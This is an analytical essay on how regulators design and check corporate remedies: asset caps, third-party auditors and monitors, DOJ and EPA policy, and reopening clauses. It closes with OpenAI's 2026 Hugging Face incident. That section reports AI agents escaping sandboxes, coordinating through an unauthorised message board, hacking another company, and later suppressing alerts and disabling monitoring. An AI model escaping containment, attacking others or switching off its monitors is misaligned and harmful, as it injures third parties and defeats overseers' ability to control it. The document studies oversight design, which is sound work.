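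The threat also depends on the regulator. The Fed's conditions left a lot to its judgement, so it could have lifted the cap early under political pressure or kept it longer than the repair required. It kept the cap through a change of chair and two changes of president. Jerome Powell, Yellen's successor, had promised Senator Elizabeth Warren in 2018 that the Fed's governors would vote on removing it rather than leave the decision to staff. A limit that a company imposes on itself, such as an AI developer's pause in training, lacks this protection because the company can lift it whenever it likes.

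American regulators changed the asset cap when they used it again. In October 2024 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency capped the assets of TD Bank's American retail banks after the group pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences. If TD missed its deadlines, the regulator could make those banks cut their assets by up to 7%. That power addresses the main weakness of the Wells Fargo order, which cost the bank little in its first year.

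It is hard to say how much the cap contributed to the eventual repair. Most of the progress came after Scharf arrived, when the cap was already 20 months old, so new management clearly mattered. But the cap may have helped bring it in, since investors had a reason to want a chief executive who could get the cap lifted, and it made heavy spending on compliance easier to defend. Citigroup offers a partial comparison. In 2020 regulators ordered it to repair its risk controls but did not cap its assets, and in July 2024 they fined it $136 million for too little progress. Repairs at very large banks seem to take years with or without a cap, so Wells Fargo's seven years do not show that the cap failed. There are too few such cases to tell how much time it saved.

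## How monitors should be chosen, paid and checked

The Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap only after an outside firm had reviewed the bank's repairs. An order that ends when the repairs work needs a reviewer who reports truthfully, even when the company would prefer a different answer. Much of the debate about how to get such a reviewer rests on anecdotes, but the evidence also includes a large experiment with pollution auditors in India and a statistical study of American corporate monitors.

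### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 many of the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution board. An audit firm could not work for the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But the factory chose and paid its auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

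Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. Their sample was 473 small and medium-sized factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile plants. They left 240 under the old system as a control group and randomly chose 233 for a treatment with four parts:

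- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These repeats were the back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

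Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of control factories, without telling the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the legal limit for fine particles in the air, but the colleges found 59% above it. Auditors placed 73% of the factories just under the limit (75% to 100% of it), while the colleges placed only 19% there. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29% of readings.

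The treatment cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked in both groups at the same time reported more pollution at the treatment factories than at the control factories, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, the treatment factories' pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower than the control group's (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of this reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control factories had extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

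The board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest factories responded. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when it found a plant slightly over the limit, but in over 70% when the plant was at more than ten times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed behaviour mainly at factories that expected the regulator to act on the findings.

Every treatment factory received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Two findings offer clues about the separate effects, but they are weaker evidence than the main result because they do not come from the random assignment. Reported pollution at treatment factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when pay for accuracy began. Auditors also became more accurate at control factories soon after the colleges back-checked one of their clients.

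Random assignment, higher pay and back-checks probably depend on one another. Higher pay without back-checks gives an auditor more money for the same false report. Back-checks without random assignment may do little, because factories will still look for auditors known to be lenient.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the back-checkers might have begun to collude with auditors if it had continued. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of $1,300 and benefits of $7,300 per factory. The method also suited the subject unusually well, because a second person can measure the same chimney ten days later. A judgement about whether a bank's managers take compliance seriously is much harder to repeat.

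### What American monitors achieved, and for how long

Corporate monitors in the United States often have to make that kind of judgement. *Out of Site, Out of Mind* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) studies 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements between the Justice Department and listed companies from 2001 to 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. It compares how the number of violations changed at companies with and without a monitor, counting violations from a public database of penalties imposed by federal agencies.

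Companies had 18% to 25% fewer violations than the comparison group while a monitor was in place, but the difference disappeared after the monitor left.

Gallo and colleagues translate the reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, but they seem to have applied the percentage to a company's average of 46 violations over all 20 years of data. An agreement with a monitor lasted about 31 months. At the average rate, a company would have had about six violations in that time, so the monitor would have prevented 1 to 1.5 of them.

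Prosecutors required monitors more often after serious offences and less often when a company had reported itself. To account for such differences, Gallo and colleagues matched companies on the terms of their agreements, their governance and other characteristics, and the result held. They also checked whether regulators were more lenient with monitored companies, and found no drop in EPA inspections. Unmeasured differences between the companies could still explain part of the result.

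Almost half of the monitors in the study were appointed after foreign bribery cases, but employment and environmental cases make up more than 60% of the violations it counts. The study is therefore better evidence of how law-abiding a company was in general than of whether it repeated its original offence. The monitors seem to have affected general compliance through the company's ethical norms, which the study measures from how executives talked on calls with investors. This part of the evidence is weaker, because executives can learn to talk about ethics without changing much else.

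Monitors who had done similar work before, or who stayed longer, were associated with more lasting changes in these norms. That is a reason to choose experienced monitors and to end their work when the company has improved rather than on a fixed date. But longer monitorships cost more. Gallo and colleagues estimate that a monitor costs about 2% of a company's net income. They also found that monitored companies produced fewer patents, even after the monitor left.

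### Who selects the monitor

In the early 2000s, American prosecutors often picked monitors themselves, which led to accusations of favouritism. In 2007 Chris Christie, then the chief federal prosecutor in New Jersey, chose John Ashcroft, who had been his boss as attorney general, to monitor Zimmer, a maker of artificial hips and knees. Ashcroft's firm expected to earn between $28 million and $52 million from the work. The following year the Justice Department issued its first general guidelines on choosing monitors.

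Companies now usually nominate candidates, and prosecutors can reject them. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *CCR Interview with Neil Getnick* (2024), Getnick traces this practice to the embarrassment over former attorney general John Ashcroft's monitorship. He calls it a "race to the bottom" because companies favour the candidate least likely to do the job well, and he wants the government to propose candidates instead. Getnick has an interest here, since he works as a monitor himself and appears with Ashcroft on an early list of monitors reported by Corporate Crime Reporter. His argument is still plausible, because it describes the same incentive that Gujarat's auditors had. But Gallo and colleagues did not compare monitors chosen in different ways, so their study cannot confirm it.

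A judge could choose the monitor instead. Judges do not depend on the company for business, and they have less reason than prosecutors to show that a settlement succeeded. But no judge supervises a non-prosecution agreement, and judges can have favourites too. Having a monitor report to a court also does not guarantee that the selection was independent. Princess Cruise Lines' monitor reported to a judge, but he had been the company's first choice.

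A lottery prevents both the company and the official from choosing a friend. It worked in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could do the same standard audit, but monitors are less interchangeable. Martinez (2026), in *Independent Monitorships, Corporate Culture, and the Limits of Compliance Reform*, argues that regulators should select monitors for their expertise, and that a good team may need to know organisational culture, risk management and the company's industry as well as the law. For some industries, only a handful of teams will qualify.

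An agency could combine the two methods by inviting applications, rejecting unqualified or conflicted teams, and choosing one of the rest at random. If five teams remained, including the company's favourite, that team would have a 20% chance of being chosen. The agency could not pick the best of the five, so it would have to set the minimum standard high. Duflo and colleagues also note that in complex fields it may be better to assign an auditor for several years, because learning a client's business is expensive.

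### Who pays, and through whom

Few agencies could afford to pay monitors from their own budgets, and there is a good argument that the company that broke the law should pay. It could do so without controlling the money by depositing the full budget with the agency or a trustee, who would then pay the monitor. The company could not then delay payment, cut the budget or offer more work in exchange for a softer report. The Gujarat experiment supports this separation, although the researchers, rather than the factories, raised the money for its central fund.

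Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands, across 66 countries. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when they had audited the same factory before, and when they had less training. The researchers did not assign auditors at random, so factories that paid for their own audits may have differed in other ways.

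The fee structure creates a separate problem. Monitors who bill by the hour earn more by extending the work, as the consultants in the foreclosure reviews did, while monitors on a flat fee profit by doing less. Gujarat's flat fee could work because the colleges were checking the readings and because, in the second year, inaccurate auditors earned a third less than accurate ones. An agency that introduced flat fees without checks would probably get less thorough reports.

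### Scope, access and the danger of an unaccountable monitor

In 2007, Vikramaditya Khanna, a law professor, and Timothy Dickinson, a lawyer who has worked as a monitor, warned of the opposite danger, that a monitor with wide powers can interfere in decisions that have little to do with the offence, while the company's managers are afraid to object and its shareholders cannot remove the monitor. One safeguard they discussed was a fiduciary duty, which would legally oblige the monitor to act in the company's interests. This would discourage wasteful spending, but it could also make the monitor reluctant to report something that would hurt the company.

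The drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb had one of the most powerful monitors. After prosecutors charged it with conspiracy to commit securities fraud, it signed a deferred prosecution agreement in 2005. As Gallo and colleagues describe, the monitor could require the company to take any steps he thought necessary for compliance. He reported to prosecutors every quarter, and senior managers could see his reports only after prosecutors reviewed them. He uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the fraud, and the company dismissed its chief executive. It later pleaded guilty to making false statements to the government.

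The monitor in this case found a crime, although critics call this kind of expansion "scope creep". Restricting what a monitor may see would be a mistake because it could prevent such discoveries. An agency can instead let the monitor read any relevant record, interview employees privately and visit without notice, but only recommend changes. If the company refused a recommendation, it would have to explain why, and the agency or court would decide. A monitor who came across an unrelated crime would report it to prosecutors and leave the investigation to them.

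In 2009, companies told GAO they were concerned about what monitors cost, how far their work extended, and how to resolve disputes with them. Naming someone in the agreement to settle disputes would address the last concern, because the company could then object without having to obstruct the monitor.

### The Justice Department's 2025 policy

The Justice Department's support for monitors has varied with the administration. About a third of the agreements under President Obama required one. In 2018, under President Trump, the department told prosecutors that many cases would not need a monitor. It largely reversed that guidance in 2021, under President Biden.

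In May 2025 the head of the department's Criminal Division again changed the standards for imposing, selecting and overseeing monitors, in *Memorandum on Selection of Monitors in Criminal Division Matters* (Galeotti, 2025). According to the law firm Benesch, prosecutors have less reason to require a monitor if other government bodies already oversee the company, or if it has a mature compliance programme. The cost must be proportionate to the seriousness of the crime and to the company's profits, size and current risks. The policy caps monitors' hourly rates and requires them to submit a budget for approval, including how many people and hours they expect to need. Morgan Lewis' *US Department of Justice Releases New Corporate Monitor Policy* (2025) adds that the company, the monitor and prosecutors must meet regularly.

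The policy's main rationale is that monitors can become an expensive burden on business. Galeotti (2025) argued in a companion memo issued the same day, *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, that excessive enforcement harms American companies and discourages them from taking risks. The fall in patents at monitored companies gives this concern some support. The Zimmer case shows why prosecutors should review a monitor's budget before the work begins.

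Linking the cost to profits is harder to justify. Suppose two chemical companies have committed the same offence and run equally dangerous plants, but one earns $20 million a year and the other $2 billion. A monitor needs about as many inspections at each. If the budget depends on profit, the monitor can afford fewer inspections at the less profitable company, even though a company short of money may be more tempted to cut corners on safety. A company can also use the budget to limit the monitor's work, as Carnival did to restrict its monitor's ship visits. Prosecutors therefore need to decide budget disputes themselves.

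Six months later, Compliance Week's *Assessing the impact of the DOJ’s monitorship policy six months in* reported that the department had ended some existing monitorships early and kept others. Owen (2026), in *Recent Changes to Criminal Division Guidance Unlikely to Impact Antitrust Division Monitorships*, expects little effect on civil antitrust cases, although he writes for a firm that sells monitoring services. Ending a monitorship early saves money, but if Gallo and colleagues are right, violations also return to their earlier level sooner.

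### Who sees the report first

A monitor usually reports to both the company and the government. *Independent Corporate Compliance Monitors as Vehicles for Restoring Social License* calls this a "split allegiance", which makes it unclear whose agent the monitor is. The conflict arises in practice when the monitor has written a draft. A monitor quoted by the Daily Journal let companies check his drafts for factual errors before he filed them with the Justice Department, and discussed his recommendations with them at length. He said he felt no pressure to soften his advice, but called it a "fine line".

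Two cases from New York show how a reviewer can give in to the bank it is reviewing. According to New York's financial regulator, Deloitte dropped a recommendation from a report on money-laundering controls at Standard Chartered, mainly because the bank objected. In 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and take no new consulting work at state-regulated banks for a year. A PwC consulting unit removed a warning from a report on how Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi handled payments involving countries under American sanctions, after the bank asked it to. In 2014 the unit paid $25 million and accepted a similar ban for two years.

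Standard Chartered later had a monitor who reported directly to the regulator. The monitor found that the bank's software was failing to flag suspicious payments, and the bank paid a further $300 million in 2014. The comparison is suggestive, but this monitor examined a later period, when the regulator was already suspicious of the bank.

Companies should still be able to correct mistakes, because a false accusation in a monitor's report can do serious damage. The monitor can send the draft to the agency and the company on the same day and ask the company to comment in writing. The agency can then see what the company wanted to change and whether the monitor agreed. Bristol-Myers Squibb's agreement went further by letting prosecutors see the report first, which protects it better but leaves errors in it for longer.

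### What the public should learn

Most monitors' reports never become public. In *Greater Transparency in Monitor Reports*, Veronica Root (now Veronica Root Martinez) summarises the dispute over whether they should. Supporters see publication as an additional check on the company's efforts, while opponents believe that employees speak more frankly when reports are confidential. Companies also fear that shareholders' lawyers will use a report that lists weak controls to sue them.

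Judge John Gleeson ordered the release of a redacted version of the monitor's report on HSBC in 2016, but the federal appeals court in New York overturned his order the next year. It ruled that the public had no right of access to the report because it was not a court document. Carnival's employees talked more readily once the monitor's reports were public, but they could also see a judge acting on what they said.

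In a 2023 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Martinez proposed public reporting of the outcomes of monitorships, according to Duke Law's *Scholarship Spotlight* (2023). This is a useful compromise because the public can learn whether the repair worked without reading every interview or trade secret. Reports could list how many recommendations the monitor made, how many the company carried out, which tests the company failed and how much the monitor cost. If monitors used the same categories, researchers could also compare ways of choosing and paying them. The evidence on those questions is poor, partly because of confidentiality.

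### Bans, back-checks and penalties for the monitor

A monitor who hopes to work for the company later has a reason to please it. The Justice Department therefore makes companies promise not to hire their monitors for a period after the monitorship ends. In 2023 the Criminal Division extended this period from two years to three, while Boeing's 2025 agreement set it at two years for the company's consultant. These bans are sensible and easy to impose, but each covers only one client. If companies nominate their monitors, a monitor known for leniency can still expect work from other companies.

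Back-checks deal with the problem more directly, because a reputation for leniency is less valuable if someone else can show that the reports were false. Under Gujarat's 20% rule, an auditor who falsified one reading had a one in five chance of a back-check on it. For an auditor who falsified *n* readings, and assuming independent checks, the chance of at least one back-check was

*1 − 0.8ⁿ*

If an agency rechecks a random fifth of a monitor's readings, it has a 67% chance of catching at least one false reading when there are five, and an 89% chance when there are ten. Checking a fifth is therefore likely to expose a monitor who lies often, but it will usually miss a single lie. For the most serious findings, such as whether a dangerous piece of equipment works, the agency should repeat every test.

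American monitorships rarely have a second firm check the monitor's work. Such a firm could retest a sample of the transactions the monitor approved, or interview some of the same employees again. It should not compete with the monitor for work or depend on the same clients. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the rechecking were a separate class of auditor and could not audit the factories in the study.

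A back-check also needs a penalty behind it. Suppose a lenient report would bring a monitoring firm $2 million of extra business, and the chance of exposure is 20%. As with a company that cuts corners, deterring the firm requires that it expect to lose at least $10 million if exposed. At a 5% chance of exposure, the figure rises to $40 million. A temporary ban from a whole market can cost a large firm that much, but repaying one fee usually cannot.

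Monitors can also lose their position for working slowly or charging too much. The Department of Justice's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021) covered agreements with state and local bodies such as police departments. The review led the department to favour capped fees and fixed terms, which a court would renew only after assessing the monitor's performance. Corporate agreements could use the same rule, provided the company did not decide on renewal.

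### Rules for the remedy itself

Even an excellent monitor can only confirm that a company carried out the remedy it promised, so monitoring cannot improve a weak remedy. The EPA has unusually detailed rules for one kind of self-designed remedy, the supplemental environmental project. A company that broke environmental law agrees to do something useful that the law does not require, and the EPA reduces its penalty in return. For example, a factory that released toxic gas might buy equipment for the local fire service.

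The EPA's 2015 policy requires the project to be connected to the violation. The company must certify that it was not already planning the project and that no other law or settlement requires it. The policy also rules out projects that the company expects to become profitable within five years, or three years for small businesses and public bodies. If the company advertises the project, it must say that the project was undertaken as part of an enforcement settlement.

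The policy also limits how much a project can reduce the penalty. The reduction is normally at most 80% of the project's cost to the company, after tax and any savings. The company must still pay a minimum in cash, generally what it gained from the violation plus 10% of the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness.

Suppose a company gained $1 million by breaking the law and faces another $2 million for the seriousness of the violation. Without a project, it pays $3 million. If it proposes a $2 million project, it can earn a credit of up to $1.6 million. It then pays $1.4 million in cash, which is above the $1.2 million minimum, and its total cost is $3.4 million, slightly more than it would have paid without the project. But if the company had secretly planned the project anyway, the settlement costs it only the $1.4 million, less than half of the original penalty. The EPA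 therefore relies heavily on the company's certificate that it had not already planned the project, which is the condition the agency can least easily verify.

This policy did not cover Volkswagen's charging investment, which would have been hard to reconcile with the rules on connection and profit. At several banks, the foreclosure settlement's $6 billion of relief would not have met the rule on existing plans.

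It is still unsettled whether such projects should be allowed at all. Critics object, as in the Volkswagen case, that the projects bypass Congress's control of spending. The Justice Department stopped using them in its civil settlements in 2020 and allowed them again in 2022. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi reinstated a ban on most settlement payments to outside organisations, with an exception for payments that directly remedy the harm. The ban restricts the once-common projects in which a company funds a charity or local group.

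### Clauses that reopen an agreement

A clause that lets the agency reopen the agreement can help when a remedy fails because the company withheld information or because nobody could have known enough at signing. The European Commission may reopen a commitment decision if the facts have changed materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the decision relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The last ground is especially useful for remedies a company designs itself, because a company that leaves out an inconvenient fact risks losing the whole settlement.

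American law on contaminated land has a similar rule. When a company agrees to clean up a site, the government may promise not to sue it again. The promise must normally exclude contamination that the government did not know about when it certified the clean-up as complete.

Reopening an agreement can be difficult in practice. In 1991 Exxon agreed to pay $900 million to settle the federal and Alaskan governments' civil claims over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The settlement let the governments ask for up to $100 million more for environmental damage that they could not have foreseen. In 2006 they requested $92 million to deal with oil still on the beaches. Exxon refused, and in 2015 the governments dropped the claim.

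A clause that depends on what people could have foreseen tends to lead to this kind of dispute. A measurable trigger is easier to enforce, such as one that reopens the agreement automatically if a back-check finds that more than 5% of the company's reported results were false. Companies will object that reopening clauses make settlements less attractive by making them less final. A narrow trigger weakens that objection, because a company that reports truthfully and does the work has little to fear from it.

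The table below rates the evidence for each design by whether it comes from an experiment, a statistical comparison or individual cases.

| Design | Problem it addresses | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, payment from a central fund and back-checks together | Auditors lie to keep clients | Strong for pollution audits; untested for corporate monitors |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Auditors gain nothing from careful work | Moderate; reports changed when the pay began, but the timing was not random |
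| A monitor inside the company | The company breaks the law again | Moderate while the monitor stays; no lasting reduction in violations |
| Experienced monitors and longer terms | Improvements fade after the monitor leaves | Weak; a correlation with changes in norms |
| Selection by an agency or court | Companies nominate lenient monitors | Weak; mostly practitioners' experience |
| Wide access with limited power | Monitors miss problems or take over decisions | Weak; individual cases |
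| Caps on rates and approved budgets | Monitors charge too much | Weak; individual cases, and a risk of too few inspections |
| Drafts sent to the agency and company together | Companies soften reports before the agency sees them | Weak; cases of altered reports show the problem, not that the design solves it |
| Public reports on outcomes | Outsiders cannot tell whether the repair worked | Weak; encouraging experience at Carnival with full reports |
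| Bans on later work for the company | Monitors hope for future contracts | Untested, but cheap |
| Fines and suspensions for monitors | False reports have no consequences | Weak; individual cases, with no measured effect on later reports |
| Rules on connection, earlier plans and profit | Companies offer remedies that cost them little | Sound in theory; hard to verify |
| Reopening clauses | Companies hide facts or new ones emerge | Weak; the *Exxon Valdez* clause produced no payment |

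## OpenAI: a developer repairs its own safety controls

In October 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed an agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over a planned restructuring, not a violation. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company, and it wanted to turn the company into a public benefit corporation, which has shareholders and a stated public purpose. Bonta supervises charitable assets in California and could have opposed the plan. He agreed not to object if OpenAI accepted certain conditions, several of them about safety. The agreement uses almost none of the designs in this table. It has no monitor, no independent tests and no penalty for a breach.

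Nine months later, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test and attacked another company. OpenAI then designed the repair itself, and no regulator had to approve it.

### The 2025 conditions

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains four main conditions on safety:

- When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
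- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit's board, has "an effective approval right" over the corporation's safety decisions. It can require safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair does not sit on the corporation's board but can attend its meetings, and receives the safety information that the board receives.
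- Senior managers must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the corporation must publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission.

Delaware, where OpenAI registered its nonprofit, issued a parallel statement with similar conditions. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, legally represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who are all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business and changed its plan after the two attorneys general intervened. The negotiations therefore preserved that oversight, which is a real safeguard.

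The memorandum is much weaker on enforcement. If OpenAI breaks a condition, Bonta can take the dispute to a San Francisco court, but the memorandum specifies no fine or remedy. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major corporate changes such as a change of control. His promise not to object to the restructuring also depended on OpenAI having withheld no material facts, which resembles the European Commission's power to reopen a decision based on misleading information. But using that condition would mean challenging the whole restructuring, a drastic response to something like a missed report.

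### How critics graded the first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that had criticised the restructuring, rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. It found OpenAI compliant on five and "presumed compliant" on eight, mostly because nothing public suggested a breach. It found OpenAI potentially noncompliant on three: the duty to consider only the mission, the duty to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and the requirement that a majority of directors be independent. It rated the other four as partly met, uncertain or not yet due.

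The eight presumptions show how little outsiders can check. For example, OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right, so the public cannot tell which decisions the right covers. The memorandum does entitle Bonta's office to a copy.

The best public evidence that the committee uses its powers is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter said the committee had formally asked for model delays twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not pushed back. But the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff.

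The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical web page marking one year of the agreement, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". Under the memorandum, OpenAI had a year to name a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety expert, about six weeks before the deadline. The page calls this a last-minute step that looked like public relations, which is harsh given that OpenAI was early. Its broader complaint about intent is stronger, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards.

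OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, described the nonprofit's role differently when he testified in the Musk case. He said the corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The corporation does employ the engineers, but the memorandum gives the nonprofit the power to overrule them on safety. OpenAI has also denied a watchdog's claim that it broke California's AI safety law when it released a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

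In May, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to renegotiate the memorandum, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). He could not cancel it on his own, because both sides must agree in writing to end it.

### A first repair that lasted about a day

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and relied on sealed-off computers, called sandboxes, to contain them. Agents escaped, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

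OpenAI had tried to repair the system before the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. In early July the agents overloaded an internal server. The managers who handled the failure did not understand how the agents were communicating. Their staff closed one security hole and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. OpenAI then restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet.

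OpenAI had fixed the server but had not dealt with what the agents were doing on it. As at Boeing, the people who knew about the risk were not in charge of the repair. OpenAI did not link its agents to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

It is not publicly known whether anyone had warned the Safety and Security Committee. Its chair receives the safety information that goes to the corporation's board, so a warning that never reached the board might not have reached him either. The committee's best-known power, over model releases, would have been of little use because the main model in the attack was a research model OpenAI did not intend to release. The committee can also require safeguards during development, but only if it knows something is wrong.

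### The repair OpenAI chose

OpenAI (2026) announced its role in the attack on 21 July and said the Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review. By the end of August it had described these main repairs:

- It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run.
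- It began moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes and restricted their access to the internet.
- It required automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning during training and tests that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack.
- It told staff to pause an activity after the most severe alerts unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.
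- It expanded training that rewards models for stopping when a task is impossible, and began building training that teaches them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

It also published a technical report, and in September it disclosed more incidents and set out a process for future disclosures.

These are substantial changes, and OpenAI says they caused significant costs and delays. But OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough. On 26 August it wrote that its largest training run remained on hold, and it restarted the run two days later. Much of the work may have been necessary anyway. OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards both because of the attack and because of the capabilities of its next model, Astra. A company that wants to sell a more capable model needs better containment to develop it, so only part of the cost of the repair counts as a penalty.

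A coalition of state attorneys general had asked for more in a letter of 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026). They criticised OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was isolated. They wanted it to stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In effect, they were asking for a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to run. This requirement would have put the burden of proof on OpenAI, as the Federal Reserve's cap did on Wells Fargo. But the letter was only a demand, so OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume its work.

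Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, also proposed remedies, asking OpenAI to release the details of the attack and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. Providing the computing power as credits for its own models could cost OpenAI less than their list price, as Microsoft's donated software would have cost Microsoft, while renting computers from someone else would cost the full amount.

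### Did the repair work?

OpenAI's main evidence comes from tests it ran after the attack. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. When it gave a model the same instructions and software controls as the public version of ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold. These results suggest that OpenAI could have prevented the attack mostly with tools it already had. They are weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this attack, and the improved monitors may still miss a different one.

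An incident on 20 September tested the new controls. According to California's later lawsuit, as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's systems detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before anyone intervened. If the alert was in the most severe category, staff took about four times as long as OpenAI's rule allows. Detection was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to notice the attack, but the sandbox failed to contain the agent and staff responded too slowly.

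Later that month, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. As in August, OpenAI itself would decide when to resume.

In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing this, since outsiders probably would not have found out. But the flaw weakens the company's repair, which depends heavily on monitors. Researchers had already warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported.

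OpenAI also promised to update its Preparedness Framework, which sets safety rules for its most capable models. The framework said OpenAI would work out safeguards for models at the "critical" risk level before it built one. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for hacking ability without having worked out those safeguards.

OpenAI had published a second set of rules, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law and European rules. It can face penalties under the California law if it breaks this framework. But the framework applies mainly to models OpenAI has released to customers, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used inside the company. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek outside input on its safety work. OpenAI therefore made its firmer promises in the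 document that carries less legal risk. That is a predictable result of letting the company draft the rules. It does not prove bad faith, since any company's lawyers would advise it to promise less where a breach is punishable.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help it check what had happened. It also brought in two research organisations to study the agents' behaviour, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes the terms of their investigation in unusual detail.

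| Question | Terms of the review |
|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewers? | OpenAI, without a regulator |
| Who paid? | Nobody paid a fee; OpenAI provided free use of its models, worth about $400,000 |
| How long did they have on site? | Six days over three visits |
| What period did they cover? | 26 June to 13 July, dates that OpenAI set |
| What could they see? | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries, supplied by OpenAI; they also interviewed nine researchers |
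| What could they not use? | The main model in the attack, or OpenAI's systems directly |
| What was out of scope? | The safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repair, and whether the attack was part of a pattern |
| Who controlled publication? | The reviewers wrote the report, but OpenAI could remove non-public information |

The report's most important limit is its scope, because the reviewers did not assess whether OpenAI's repair would prevent another attack. They explained how about 1,200 agents came to work together and why about 700 of them joined the attack, so the report is good evidence about the incident but provides none about the remedy. OpenAI later said it had "commissioned" the report, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. That word could suggest an ordinary paid audit, but the reviewers had refused payment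 as a matter of policy.

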